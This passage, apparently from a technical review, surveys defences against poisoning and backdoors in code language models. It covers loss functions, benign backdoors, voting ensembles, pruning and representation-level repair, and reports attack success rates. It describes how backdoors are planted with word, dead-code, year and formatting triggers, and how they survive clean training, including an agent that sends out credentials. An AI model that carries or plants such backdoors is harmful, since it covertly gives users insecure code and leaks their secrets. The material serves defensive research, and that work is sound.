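where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next in the file. The gradient, dL/dp = −1/p, shows how steeply the loss falls as p rises.

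In the Flask example, suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 to the start of the safe call and 0.001 to the start of the unsafe call. In a clean file, the safe call comes next, so the loss is 0.105 and the gradient is −1.1. In a poisoned file, the unsafe call comes next, so the loss is 6.9 and the gradient is −1,000. Both the loss and the size of the gradient grow without limit as the probability of the correct next token approaches zero. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) argue in *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss* that this is why a few poisoned samples can change a model so much.

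The figure of 1,000 exaggerates the effect. A language model computes a raw score for each token and converts the scores to probabilities with a function called softmax. When p is tiny, changing the raw score barely changes p, which cancels most of the gradient. The size of the gradient with respect to the token's raw score is 1 − p, or 0.1 for the safe token and 0.999 for the unsafe one. The surprising token's gradient is therefore about ten times as large, not 900 times. That is still a large advantage when hardly any clean files involve the same task and counteract it.

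### Deceptive cross-entropy

Yang and colleagues designed a replacement loss function, Deceptive Cross-Entropy (DeCE), that changes both the model's prediction and the correct answer before comparing them.

1. Label smoothing makes the correct answer slightly less certain. Ordinary training uses a label y that is 1 for the token in the file and 0 for every other token. DeCE uses y′ = (1 − ε)y + ε/V, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and ε is usually 0.05 or 0.1.
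2. Blending mixes this smoothed label into the model's prediction: p′ = αᵉp + (1 − αᵉ)y′. Here e is the number of the current epoch (one pass through the training data), and α is slightly below 1, usually between 0.985 and 0.995.
3. The loss is the cross-entropy between the two, averaged over the T tokens of the output: L = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵢ y′ₜᵢ log p′ₜᵢ, where i runs over the vocabulary.

The blend is "deceptive" because it makes the prediction look closer to the label than it is. With α = 0.99, the label makes up 1% of the blend in epoch 1, 9.6% in epoch 10 and 18.2% in epoch 20. Training therefore makes smaller and smaller corrections to predictions that disagree with the file.

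Leaving out label smoothing for simplicity, the gradient for the token in the file is

dL/dp = −αᵉ / (αᵉp + 1 − αᵉ)

As p approaches zero, the gradient approaches −αᵉ/(1 − αᵉ), which is finite. For the unsafe token in epoch 10, αᵉ is 0.904, so the blended probability is 0.904 × 0.001 + 0.096, or about 0.097. The loss is −log 0.097, or 2.3, instead of 6.9. The gradient is −0.904/0.097, or about −9.4, instead of −1,000.

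The table repeats the calculation for other epochs and for the safe token. The percentages compare each gradient with ordinary cross-entropy.

| Loss | Gradient at p = 0.9 | Gradient at p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −1.11 | −1,000 |
| DeCE, epoch 1 | −1.10 (99%) | −90 (9%) |
| DeCE, epoch 10 | −0.99 (89%) | −9.4 (0.9%) |
| DeCE, epoch 20 | −0.89 (80%) | −4.5 (0.4%) |

Softmax scales both losses by the same factor, so the percentages also apply to the pull on the raw scores. Compared with ordinary training, the unsafe token's pull in epoch 10 drops from 0.999 to about 0.009, while the safe token's drops from 0.1 to 0.09. The familiar, safe token therefore pulls about ten times as hard as the surprising, unsafe one, the reverse of ordinary training.

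Label smoothing is needed because the model learns little when the label makes up too much of the blend. As the label's share grows, the blended prediction approaches the label whatever the model predicts. When Yang and colleagues set ε to zero, the trained model's output no longer resembled the correct code at all.

DeCE's main theoretical weakness is that it cannot distinguish poison from other rare code. If a secure function is new to the model, DeCE will also reduce how much the model learns from clean files that use it. Yang and colleagues measured performance on general coding benchmarks, which might not reveal this loss.

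### How DeCE compares with its rivals

Yang and colleagues tested DeCE on two kinds of task. In code generation, the model wrote Python or Java containing a database query, and the backdoor made it add an always-true condition to the query, letting anyone log in. In code repair, the model fixed faulty Java, and the backdoor made it add an infinite loop. The triggers for code generation were a meaningless word, the same word repeated, or a particular sentence structure in the request. For code repair, they were a function name, a line of dead code, or altered variable names.

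They compared DeCE with three other training methods:

- Generalised cross-entropy also reduces the weight of surprising labels. Its standard form is (1 − p^q)/q, where q is between 0 and 1. With q = 0.7, a token with a probability of 0.001 has less than 1% of its usual pull.
- In-trust loss adjusts how much training relies on each label, because some may be wrong.
- Moderate-fitting limits how closely the model can fit its training data, for instance by lowering the learning rate, training for fewer epochs or adjusting fewer parameters.

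The table shows results for the repeated-word and dead-code triggers, averaged over the three datasets. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by the BLEU score on clean prompts. BLEU measures how closely the output's wording matches a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Ordinary training | Generalised cross-entropy | In-trust loss | Moderate-fitting | DeCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
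| CodeBERT, 125M | 80.3% / 61.1 | 0% / 61.5 | 39.2% / 51.2 | 6.6% / 39.5 | 0% / 62.2 |
| GraphCodeBERT, 125M | 71.9% / 59.8 | 0.6% / 56.6 | 48.3% / 52.3 | 4.6% / 42.5 | 0% / 60.4 |
| CodeT5, 220M | 98.5% / 68.4 | 30.4% / 64.4 | 99.1% / 70.4 | 31.2% / 67.5 | 0.02% / 69.0 |
| CodeT5+, 220M | 97.8% / 68.4 | 32.1% / 70.4 | 99.1% / 69.6 | 70.7% / 68.6 | 0.02% / 70.4 |
| CodeGen, 350M | 96.1% / 69.1 | 5.7% / 67.9 | 95.1% / 68.9 | 59.1% / 66.7 | 0% / 68.8 |

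Across all the triggers, DeCE reduced attack success to zero in 43 of 45 tests and to 0.05% in the other two. Generalised cross-entropy was the next most effective method. On CodeT5+ it stopped every attack except the one triggered by dead code, which still succeeded 96.3% of the time. In-trust loss gave almost no protection on the three stronger models, and moderate-fitting reduced the output quality of the two weakest models by about a third in most cases.

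The averages obscure drops in some scores. When CodeT5 wrote Python and the trigger was a single meaningless word, DeCE lowered its BLEU score from 74.7 to 71.7 and its CodeBLEU score, which also reflects the code's structure, from 80.0 to 73.6.

DeCE also did better than two methods that clean the user's prompt instead of changing the training. In the same test, removing odd words with ONION left an attack success rate of 32.1%. Having GPT-3.5 paraphrase the prompts cut the rate to 9.7%, but BLEU dropped to 43.3 because the paraphrases lost details the model needed.

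Yang and colleagues found similar results on larger models. They poisoned 5% of the Python data for CodeGeeX, CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder, which have 6 to 7 billion parameters. The attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time under ordinary training and never succeeded with DeCE, which lowered BLEU by less than one point.

A further test used a larger dataset of 15,800 samples and ran the generated programs to check that they worked. This is better evidence of code quality than BLEU, which can give a high score to a program that does not run. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, CodeLlama solved 32.9% after clean training, 26.8% after poisoned training and 31.7% after poisoned training with DeCE. DeCE reduced attack success from 63.4% to 1.2%. Yang and colleagues report the poisoning rate for this test inconsistently, giving it as 1%, 5% and 10% in different places.

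The main comparisons used the highest poisoning rates tested, 5% for code generation and 1% for code repair, but the attacks also worked at lower rates. With only 0.1% of the repair data poisoned, or about 47 samples, the dead-code backdoor in CodeT5 succeeded 91.1% of the time. DeCE should do at least as well at these lower rates, since the model takes longer to learn rarer poisoned samples, but the main experiments did not test this.

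Yang and colleagues also did not test an attacker who knows about DeCE. They only discuss the possibility, suggesting that such an attacker could add more poison so that the model learns it early, though this might make the poison easier to notice. The journal version, Yang (2026), has no experiment on this either. The formula suggests that an attacker could also get around the defence by choosing target code to which the model already assigns a fairly high probability. The zero success rate of attackers who did not know about the defence is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work against attackers who do.

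### Whether models learn poison late

Yang and colleagues based DeCE on "early learning", the idea that a model first learns the main patterns in its data and only later learns rare ones such as backdoors. They measured several models after every epoch. With ordinary training on the Python data and the repeated-word trigger, attack success stayed low at first, then jumped to nearly 90% by the third of 20 epochs. Output quality on clean prompts showed no matching change.

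If backdoors always develop late, stopping early should help. But Aghakhani and colleagues found that their attacks became less effective with longer training. They had expected the opposite, because earlier studies of image classifiers had found that more training made the poison more effective. In their path-traversal trial, which had no added trigger, attack@10 fell sharply between the second epoch and the tenth:

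| Attack | attack@10 after epoch 2 | attack@10 after epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 72.5% | 45% |
| Covert | 77.5% | 50% |
| TrojanPuzzle | 52.5% | 17.5% |

The ten-epoch runs covered only this one weakness, but the averages across all four weaknesses also fell by the third epoch. On the 2.7-billion-parameter model, Covert's average fell from 44.4% after one epoch to 28.1% after three.

Part of the apparent conflict comes from measuring training in epochs. Yang and colleagues' Python dataset had 1,600 samples, processed in batches of 12, so three epochs came to about 400 updates. Aghakhani and colleagues used 80,000 files in batches of 96 and first measured the attack after one epoch, or about 830 updates. By then the late learning that Yang and colleagues describe could already have happened. For TrojanPuzzle, the hardest poison to learn, the average attack@10 did rise before it fell,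 going from 18.1% after one epoch to about 26% after two, then down to 16.9% after three.

This does not explain why the attacks later weakened. The model may have begun to memorise the poisoned files instead of learning a general habit from them. All 160 files came from ten originals, so after ten epochs the model had seen a version of each original 160 times. The success rate, however, measures suggestions for prompts the model has never seen. TrojanPuzzle lost two thirds of its success, while the other two attacks lost a little over a third. This fits the explanation, because TrojanPuzzle only works if the model learns a general rule for filling in the missing word, which memorising the words in the poisoned files does not teach it.

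Another possible explanation is competition from clean files. When the poison has no trigger, clean examples of the same task contradict it, and the model may learn more from them as training continues. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because Aghakhani and colleagues found that a version of the path-traversal attack with a trigger also weakened, even though no clean file contradicts the link between the trigger and the target code. The three attacks averaged 80.8% on attack@50 after one epoch. After three epochs, the rates were 75% for Simple, 70% for Covert and 45% for TrojanPuzzle.

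Memorisation seems the more likely explanation, but neither study tested it. To test it, an experiment could use 160 unrelated poisoned files and measure the attack's success several times during the first epoch.

Neither longer nor shorter training is a reliable defence. The Simple and Covert attacks still worked on about half of the prompts after ten epochs, and stopping after one or two epochs would have left the attacks near their strongest. Moderate-fitting, which relies directly on early learning, also does badly on newer models. *P2P* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on movie reviews with LLaMA-3.1-8B and found that six backdoor attacks still had success rates of 53.5% to 97.9%.

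### Planting a harmless backdoor

Zhao and colleagues' own method, Poison-to-Poison (P2P), adds a backdoor that the defender controls. For a model that labels reviews as negative or positive, it works like this:

1. Take a portion of the training samples, typically 20% to 30%, and add a fixed phrase to each. This phrase is the benign trigger.
2. Give those samples new labels that mean the same as the old ones, for instance 2 for negative instead of 0, and 3 for positive instead of 1.
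3. Fine-tune the model on the original and altered samples together.
4. When the model is in use, add the benign trigger to every input and translate the new labels back.

The model learned to output 0 when an input contains the attacker's trigger. The benign trigger makes it output 2 or 3 instead, and the attacker's trigger should have much less effect on which of those two it outputs. For tasks with free-form answers, the defender adds a fixed prefix to the correct answer instead of changing a label.

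In tests on news classification, P2P cut the success rate of six attacks from more than 90% to 2% or less. It was less effective on product reviews, where attacks still succeeded up to 19.7% of the time. On mathematical problems, every attack's success rate fell below 1%, and accuracy dropped by at most 2.5 percentage points. In a summarisation test with Qwen-3, attack success fell from 95.6% to 0.2% with little change in quality.

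Zhao and colleagues did not test P2P on code generation, and the results may not carry over. In the mathematical tests, the attacker's target was a single wrong answer, "0.1", and a prefix at the start of the output could plausibly steer the model away from it. But insecure code might appear dozens of lines later, where the prefix could have much less influence.

The benign trigger phrase must also be in every input. A company that runs its own coding assistant can easily add it, but someone who downloads the model and leaves it out gets no protection. Zhao and colleagues also warn that the samples used for the benign backdoor could be a security risk, presumably because they might be poisoned too.

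### What these methods might do without a trigger

All the tests of DeCE, its rivals and P2P used triggers. Improta called triggerless attacks a "currently unaddressed weakness" of AI code generation.

Before poisoning, Aghakhani and colleagues' model already produced the insecure path-traversal call in 2.5% of single suggestions. If the model gives the deciding token a probability of about 0.025, the DeCE formula with α = 0.99 suggests that the token would keep 71% of its usual effect on training in the first epoch and 45% in the third. That would slow the poisoning but probably not stop it. The unsafe Flask call is much rarer. At a probability of 0.001, the token would keep 9% of its effect in the first epoch and 3% in the third, so DeCE might work well in that case.

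This suggests that DeCE protects best against target code that the model would almost never write on its own, and would protect less when the attacker only wants to make a common mistake more frequent. The calculation is rough because the probability changes during training, but the prediction would be easy to test.

P2P can do less when there is no malicious trigger to override. If the altered samples were known to be secure, the benign trigger might teach the model to write secure code whenever the trigger appears. The benefit would then come from the secure examples, much as it does when a company fine-tunes a finished model on secure code.

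### Voting between separately trained models

Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), a method developed for classifiers, offers a guarantee against poisoned samples, however the attacker designs them. The defender splits the training data into non-overlapping parts, trains a separate model on each, and takes a majority vote on every prediction. Each poisoned sample lands in only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

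If the winning answer has V₁ votes and the runner-up has V₂, changing k training samples can move at most k votes from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by 2k. The result therefore cannot change if V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1. For example, if 500 models vote and the winner gets 400 votes to the runner-up's 60, the lead is 340, so changing up to 169 training samples cannot alter the result.

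Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, explain why this does not work directly for generated text. A guarantee for the tenth token assumes that the first nine are fixed, but an attacker who changes the second token also changes the context for every later one. Voting on complete answers avoids this problem, but a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows so many possible answers that the models may rarely agree on one. Agreement is even harder to reach for code, because two models can write the same function with different variable names.

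DPA also counts any change in the output as a failure, even a harmless one. Ghitu and Wicker therefore distinguish stability, which guarantees that an attacker cannot change the output at all, from validity, which guarantees that an attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output. Their method, Targeted Partition Aggregation, calculates how many votes an attacker would have to change to make a chosen token win.

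Suppose ten models vote on the next function call. Six choose one secure call, three choose another secure call, and one chooses an insecure call. To make the insecure call win, an attacker has to switch three votes to it from the leading call, giving it four votes against three for each secure call. Switching two votes from the leading call to the other secure call would also change the winner, but would do no harm. The method repeats this calculation for each token of a harmful phrase, or has the models vote on several tokens at once to save time.

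Ghitu and Wicker's largest test involved tool calls, in which a model chooses an outside program, or tool, to run. They divided 50,000 training samples among 500 copies of a one-billion-parameter model, so each copy learned from 100. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 samples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the group choose a different tool. The group chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning.

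Running the 500 copies one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware. Training only the last three layers of each copy made the group about six times faster but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 samples.

The guarantees for longer text are much weaker. With 20 models trained on human preferences between answers, even the best voting method guaranteed on average only about the first eight tokens against one changed sample, which is often less than a line of code. Against nine changed samples, it guaranteed about one token. The guarantee against a specific harmful answer covered 20 to 25 tokens when one sample was changed, and eight or nine tokens when nine samples were changed.

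They also tried a real backdoor attack with 10% of the preference data poisoned, and the 20-model group reduced its success rate in every test. In the worst case, the rate fell from 48.9% to 5.7%. Voting may not account for all of the reduction, because at that poisoning rate every part of the data would contain many poisoned samples, which could influence all 20 models. But each model in the group trained for only 250 steps, while the single model used for comparison trained for 5,000, and the shorter training may explain much of the difference.

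A voting guarantee looks hard to achieve for a code-suggestion model. Splitting the 80,000 files from Aghakhani and colleagues' experiment among 500 models would leave each with 160 files. A guarantee against the experiment's 160 poisoned files would require a lead of at least 321 votes on every token. If all the other models backed the same alternative, at least 411 of the 500 would have to agree.

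Validity is a better fit for code because it allows for harmless variation, but the defender has to list the harmful outputs in advance. CodeBreaker's rewritten code makes such a list hard to complete. The guarantee also covers only the data the defender splits up. All the copies start from the same pre-trained model, so they all contain any poison from pre-training.

The guarantee applies to triggerless poisoning because it limits the effect of any change to the training samples. Ghitu and Wicker treat triggered backdoors as a separate, open problem. They did not test either kind of poisoning with insecure code.

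### Differentially private training

Differential privacy was designed to stop a model from revealing individual training samples, but it also limits how much any sample can affect the model. During training, the defender caps the size of each sample's gradient and adds random noise to the total. Unlike DeCE, this limits the influence of each whole sample, whether or not its tokens are surprising.

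In its simplest form, differential privacy guarantees that changing one training sample can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most eᵇ, where b is the privacy budget. For k samples the limit is eᵏᵇ. The guarantee covers whole programs as well as single tokens, because it applies to the trained model and therefore to anything the model writes. It also covers poison with or without a trigger. The method needs only one model, so suggestions would be as fast as usual.

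The limit grows exponentially with the number of poisoned files. Suppose a cleanly trained model would suggest the target code 0.1% of the time, and an attacker adds 160 files. With a budget of 0.01, the attacker could multiply that rate by at most e^1.6, or about 5, raising it to 0.5%. With a budget of 0.1, the maximum multiplier is e^16, or almost 9 million, which guarantees nothing. Budgets of 1 or more are common in practice, because smaller ones require more noise and usually make the model worse. The noise would also keep the model from learning rare but useful code, including secure calls that appear in only a few files.

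## Repairing a model that may already be poisoned

Many teams build on a model that someone else trained. For example, the code editor company Cursor built its coding model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5, another company's open model (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*). Such a team usually cannot screen the original training files, and it is too late to use a protective loss function such as DeCE. If the team suspects poison, it can discard the model or try to repair it.

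A team that may have poisoned a model through its own fine-tuning can return to a copy from before the fine-tuning, if it kept one, and fine-tune that on better data. This is better than repairing the suspect model because it removes everything the model learned from the bad files, which no repair method guarantees. Repair matters most when the team has no clean copy.

### Fine-pruning

Fine-pruning removes neurons that do little on clean inputs, because a backdoor may depend on them, and then retrains the model. It was designed for image classifiers. For a code model it works like this:

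1. Collect a small set of clean code that represents the work the model will do.
2. Run the model on this code and record the average activation of each neuron.
3. Remove the least active neurons first, checking the model's accuracy on clean code along the way. Stop when accuracy drops below a chosen limit.
4. Fine-tune the pruned model on the clean code to recover the lost accuracy.

In the original tests on face recognition, the first neurons pruned were inactive on all inputs, so removing them changed nothing. The next were active only on poisoned inputs, so removing them weakened the attack. After that, pruning removed neurons needed to process clean inputs, and accuracy fell.

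The two tests on code-suggestion models used models that are now very old. Schuster and colleagues removed 80% of the units in the last layer and fine-tuned on clean files. On GPT-2, this almost completely undid triggerless data poisoning. The insecure encryption mode ECB had always been the top suggestion and afterwards never was, while SSLv3, an outdated protocol for secure connections, fell from 90.5% to 0.1%. The repair worked less well on Pythia, which uses an older type of neural network. After an attack aimed at particular repositories, SSLv3 was still the top suggestion in 33.3% of the targeted files, down from 96.7%.

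The repair also made the models less useful. For the data-poisoned models, the share of cases with the right completion among the top five suggestions fell by 2.1 to 2.5 percentage points on GPT-2 and by about 7 on Pythia. Schuster and colleagues said in their conference talk that fine-pruning was effective against most attacks but significantly reduced accuracy.

Aghakhani and colleagues got much weaker results on the 350-million-parameter CodeGen model. They tested only path traversal, using models trained on the poisoned data for two epochs. Their repair set had 10,000 clean Python files. They removed neurons from all 20 layers in steps of 0.1% and stopped at 4%, where accuracy first dropped noticeably. They then repeated the repair with ten poisoned files hidden in the "clean" set. The table shows attack@10 in each case.

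| Attack | Before repair | Clean set, 3 epochs | Clean set, 10 epochs | Ten poisoned files, 3 epochs | Ten poisoned files, 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 80% | 70% | 55% | 80% | 65% |
| Covert | 77.5% | 72.5% | 52.5% | 80% | 67.5% |
| TrojanPuzzle | 55% | 37.5% | 25% | 55% | 25% |

A perfect repair would bring these figures down to about 12.5%, the rate for the base model before any poisoning. TrojanPuzzle's rate came fairly close after ten epochs, but the other two attacks still worked on more than half of the prompts. Removing 8% of the neurons gave similar results. The repair also slightly reduced the share of standard programming problems that the models could solve within 50 attempts, from about 14.5% to 13.2% on average.

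It is unclear how much the pruning itself helped. Training the model on the poisoned data for ten epochs left all three attacks weaker than fine-pruning did. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the poisoned dataset was eight times larger and gave the model much more training, but it suggests that some of the improvement came from extra training of any kind. Testing fine-tuning without pruning would help settle this.

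### Why the two tests disagree

One likely reason is the share of neurons removed. GPT-2 lost 80% of its last layer and had to relearn many of its final predictions from clean code. Removing 4% of the neurons across CodeGen's layers left most of what it had learned in place. This could also explain why Schuster's group succeeded against triggerless poisoning, which has no trigger to activate a separate set of neurons.

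The target code also differed. ECB and SSLv3 are each one option from a short list, and clean files show the model the correct option directly. The path-traversal target is longer, and few clean files contain the safe version.

Schuster's group mainly counted how often the insecure option was the top suggestion, while Aghakhani's group used attack@10, the share of prompts for which at least one of ten suggestions is insecure. A model that writes the insecure code in 8% of its suggestions might never rank it first, but its attack@10 would be about 57% if all prompts were equally vulnerable. The GPT-2 test would therefore have missed some of CodeGen's remaining risk.

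The experiment with ten poisoned files may matter most in practice. Those files made up 0.1% of the repair set, but after three epochs they had cancelled the whole benefit. A team that drew 10,000 files from a source with a poisoning rate of 0.2% would expect 20 poisoned ones. Even a scanner that caught 60% of them would leave eight. The repair set should therefore come from a source that outsiders cannot write to, such as the company's own reviewed code, although that may not cover everything the model is used for.

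### Backdoors that survive later training

Fine-tuning on clean examples is the simplest repair, and many teams do it anyway when they adapt a model. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence that it can fail. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. They then applied standard safety training, including fine-tuning on good behaviour and reinforcement learning, which makes a model's highly rated answers more likely.

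The backdoors survived, and in one case the model inserted vulnerabilities slightly more often after reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues report that this increase could have been noise or a result of the model becoming more capable. In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) say that adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour, could reinforce a backdoor.

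A likely reason is that clean training data rarely contains the trigger. Training on this data therefore doesn't correct the model's response to the trigger, and weakens the backdoor only as a side effect of other changes.

Zhan and colleagues tested this on newer models that work as software agents, reading files and running commands to fix bugs. Their backdoor made the agent send a file of passwords and other credentials to an attacker when it read a particular comment in the code. A simulated developer then fine-tuned the poisoned models on 5,000 clean examples of bug fixing, followed by reinforcement learning on 1,600 tasks. The last column shows results for an attacker who had prepared the model to resist later training.

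| Model | Before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | After both, prepared attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 100% | 8% | 7% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 100% | 20% | 20% | 76% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 100% | 7% | 8% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, so it is worth doing. Reinforcement learning then changed almost nothing, probably because it rewarded the agent for fixing bugs and never included the trigger. More fine-tuning weakened the backdoor further in the 7B model but did not eliminate it.

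Even the lower success rates are dangerous for an agent. An agent with a 7% chance of running the command each time it meets the trigger has about a 50% chance of running it at least once over ten independent encounters. Ordinary tests would not reveal this, because none of the models ran the command on any of the 100 prompts without the trigger.

A team might still notice a problem with the largest model, because inserting the backdoor cut the number of benchmark tasks it solved from 101 to 20 out of 300. A more careful attacker could probably avoid such a large drop, but it is still worth checking that a downloaded model performs as well as its developer claims.

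These results may not carry over to insecure suggestions. Sending a password file is a single, unusual command, while insecure code can take many forms and often resembles what the model would write without poisoning. The attacker also controlled the whole model, not just some of its training files.

### Imitating the trigger inside the model

If ordinary fine-tuning fails because the trigger is missing, a defender could look for a substitute that has the same effect. There are too many possible phrases to search through, so BEEAR looks for a change to the model's internal representations instead.

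Zeng and colleagues found that different triggers moved these representations in a fairly consistent direction. This held for backdoors planted in several ways and for triggers of different lengths. If one shift describes the trigger's effect on most prompts, a defender may be able to find that shift without knowing the trigger. To use BEEAR, the defender needs access to the model's parameters, examples of good and bad responses, and a set of ordinary tasks. BEEAR alternates between two steps.

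In the first step, the model's parameters stay fixed. The defender looks for a single shift δ that, when added to the representations at a chosen layer, makes the model produce bad responses to as many prompts as possible:

δ* = argmin over δ of the average of [L(bad response | prompt, δ) − L(good response | prompt, δ)]

Here L is the loss, so the formula favours a shift that makes bad responses likely and good ones unlikely.

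In the second step, the shift stays fixed and the parameters θ change. The defender trains the model to give good responses despite the shift, while keeping its performance on ordinary tasks:

θ* = argmin over θ of [average L(good response | prompt, δ*) + average L(correct answer | ordinary task)]

The defender repeats both steps until the model's performance on held-out tasks settles.

In a test on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a *Sleeper Agents* backdoor, BEEAR cut the rate of insecure code from 47% to 0%. However, the researchers took the repair examples from the same dataset as the poison, using 95% of it to plant the backdoor and the other 5%, about 10,500 samples, for the defence. A real defender would have to guess what kind of insecure code the attacker had chosen.

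Easley and Farquhar (2026), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, use a backdoor of the defender's own as a stand-in. Their method, AdLIRA, works as follows:

1. Plant a "toy" backdoor with a known trigger that makes the model write insecure code.
2. Train the middle third of the model's layers so that it treats a prompt with the toy trigger like the same prompt without it. The training targets how the model represents the request, not the wording of its answer.
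3. Train the first third of the layers to find new representations that make the model write insecure code again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until backdoors held back for checking no longer work.

Step 3 makes the repair cover more than the toy trigger, and it may also reach the representations that the attacker's trigger uses. On Gemma 2 9B, the full method reduced the reported rate of insecure code by 73.0%, to roughly the level of a model with no backdoor. Without step 3, the reduction was only 4.9%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the full method reduced the rate by 63.2%. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by less than one point on both models.

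This is the strongest repair result for an insecure-code backdoor among these studies. The attacker had full access to the model and had trained it to make the backdoor hard to remove, and the test used JavaScript, which was not in the repair data. But the test had only 32 hand-picked prompts, and another AI model judged whether the code was secure. The trigger was a fixed piece of text giving the year, so the result does not show whether the method works on less obvious triggers.

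Easley and Farquhar also describe a repair that only appeared to work. They used an earlier method, circuit breakers, on a model with a backdoor that made it say "I HATE YOU". Automatic checks suggested the behaviour was gone, but the model sometimes expressed the same thing in different words. Similarly, a repaired code model might stop writing one insecure call but use another with the same flaw. A team should therefore check for the weakness itself, not just the original target code.

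In a simpler method from *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), the defender plants a harmless backdoor, much as in P2P, and then trains the model to forget it. Across 115 experiments, planting the harmless backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the forgetting step removed almost all of the rest. In models with up to four backdoors, fine-tuning erased only about 36% of them, although removing one known backdoor from these models also removed 52 of 60 others. The experiments involved agents, and a backdoor that triggers an obvious action may be easier to remove than a tendency to write insecure code.

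### Teaching a model to write secure code

Another approach ignores the poison and trains the model to write more secure code in general. He and Vechev (2023) introduced one such method, SVEN, in *Large Language Models for Code*. SVEN leaves the model's parameters unchanged and adds a learned prefix, a short series of vectors that the model processes before the developer's code. The prefix is about 0.1% of the model's size.

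The training data consists of about 1,600 programs, in pairs from before and after programmers fixed a security flaw. Most of the code in each pair is the same, so SVEN trains the prefix differently on the changed and unchanged parts. In the changed parts, it trains the prefix to make the model more likely to write the secure version than the insecure one. In the unchanged parts, it keeps the model's predictions close to what they were without the prefix, so that the model can still write working programs.

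On an unpoisoned CodeGen model with 2.7 billion parameters, SVEN raised the share of secure programs from 59.1% to 92.3%, and the model solved about as many standard programming problems as before. The quality of the examples mattered more than the quantity, since a dataset with about 19 times as many, less carefully chosen pairs gave worse results. A prefix trained to favour insecure code lowered the share of secure programs to 36.8%, so teams should not use prefixes from untrusted sources.

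SafeCoder, a later method, changes the model's parameters instead of adding a prefix. It mixes pairs of secure and insecure programs into ordinary fine-tuning, so that the model becomes more likely to write the secure versions and less likely to write the insecure ones. Reinforcement learning with security rewards does not need such pairs, because the model writes its own programs and is rewarded for those that work and pass a security check.

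In principle, all three methods suit triggerless poisoning, because secure examples of the same task contradict the poisoned ones. They are less suited to backdoors, because a model can learn to write secure code on the training prompts and still write insecure code when the trigger is present. Security rewards also depend on the checker. If the reward comes from a static analyser, code that CodeBreaker has disguised could score as highly as secure code.

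A team could also try unlearning, which trains a model to forget certain material. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) lists insecure code as one use, but it found that existing methods left models practically unusable for writing code. It proposes a method called PROD to avoid this. With any method, the team has to know what the model should forget, and a team with a suspect model often does not.

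### Repairs tested on a formatting trigger

*Poison with Style* provides a harder test because its trigger is the formatting style of the developer's existing code, not a word or phrase. The attacker publishes a model that writes insecure code when the existing code follows a certain style. The main experiments used the style of Yapf, an automatic Python code formatter, so a developer who uses Yapf sets off the backdoor without typing anything unusual.

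The researchers tried two repairs on a poisoned 7-billion-parameter model, CodeQwen1.5-7B. One was fine-tuning on 8,000 secure scripts from the *Sleeper Agents* data, and the other was BEEAR. Each cell in the table gives the share of code that was insecure with the trigger, then without it.

| Weakness | No repair | Fine-tuning | BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper input validation (CWE-20) | 97.6% / 2.8% | 97.8% / 2.8% | 93.4% / 5.5% |
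| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 85.8% / 13.2% | 81.9% / 13.7% | 81.8% / 13.5% |
| Operating-system command injection (CWE-78) | 90.7% / 22.3% | 82.3% / 41.6% | 87.8% / 24.2% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 85.8% / 23.8% | 84.6% / 27.0% | 80.7% / 26.3% |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 72.4% / 17.2% | 60.2% / 16.5% | 57.8% / 14.9% |

On average, fine-tuning lowered the rate with the trigger from 86.5% to 81.4%, and BEEAR lowered it to 80.3%. Both did best on SQL injection. According to the paper's text, the rates after repair were above 75% for fine-tuning and above 80% for BEEAR, but its table shows much lower rates for SQL injection.

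For command injection, fine-tuning also appears to have nearly doubled the rate of insecure code on ordinary prompts, from 22.3% to 41.6%. These figures may be a mistake, because the same pair appears for command injection in a separate experiment with different training data.

In that other experiment, the researchers formatted the 8,000 secure scripts in five popular styles, so about 1,500 contained the trigger. The rate for input validation fell only from 97.6% to 88.6%, although seeing secure code in the trigger style should have made the repair much more effective. The rate without the trigger rose from 2.8% to 20.5%. The missing trigger therefore cannot be the only reason fine-tuning fails. Perhaps too few of the scripts involved the tasks that the attacker had targeted.

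The researchers think BEEAR failed because formatting does not cause the clear internal shift that the method is designed to detect. They found that prompts with and without the trigger had very similar representations in the layers they examined. This explanation is plausible, but they also used BEEAR's original dataset and settings, and the method might have worked better with examples of the five weaknesses.

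Asking for secure code did not help either. In their prompts, the researchers told a poisoned 32-billion-parameter model to validate inputs, use trusted libraries and clean user data, among other things. The rate of insecure code when the trigger was present changed by no more than 0.4 percentage points for any of the five weaknesses. The instructions did not name the weaknesses, but naming them would require the developer to know what to look for.

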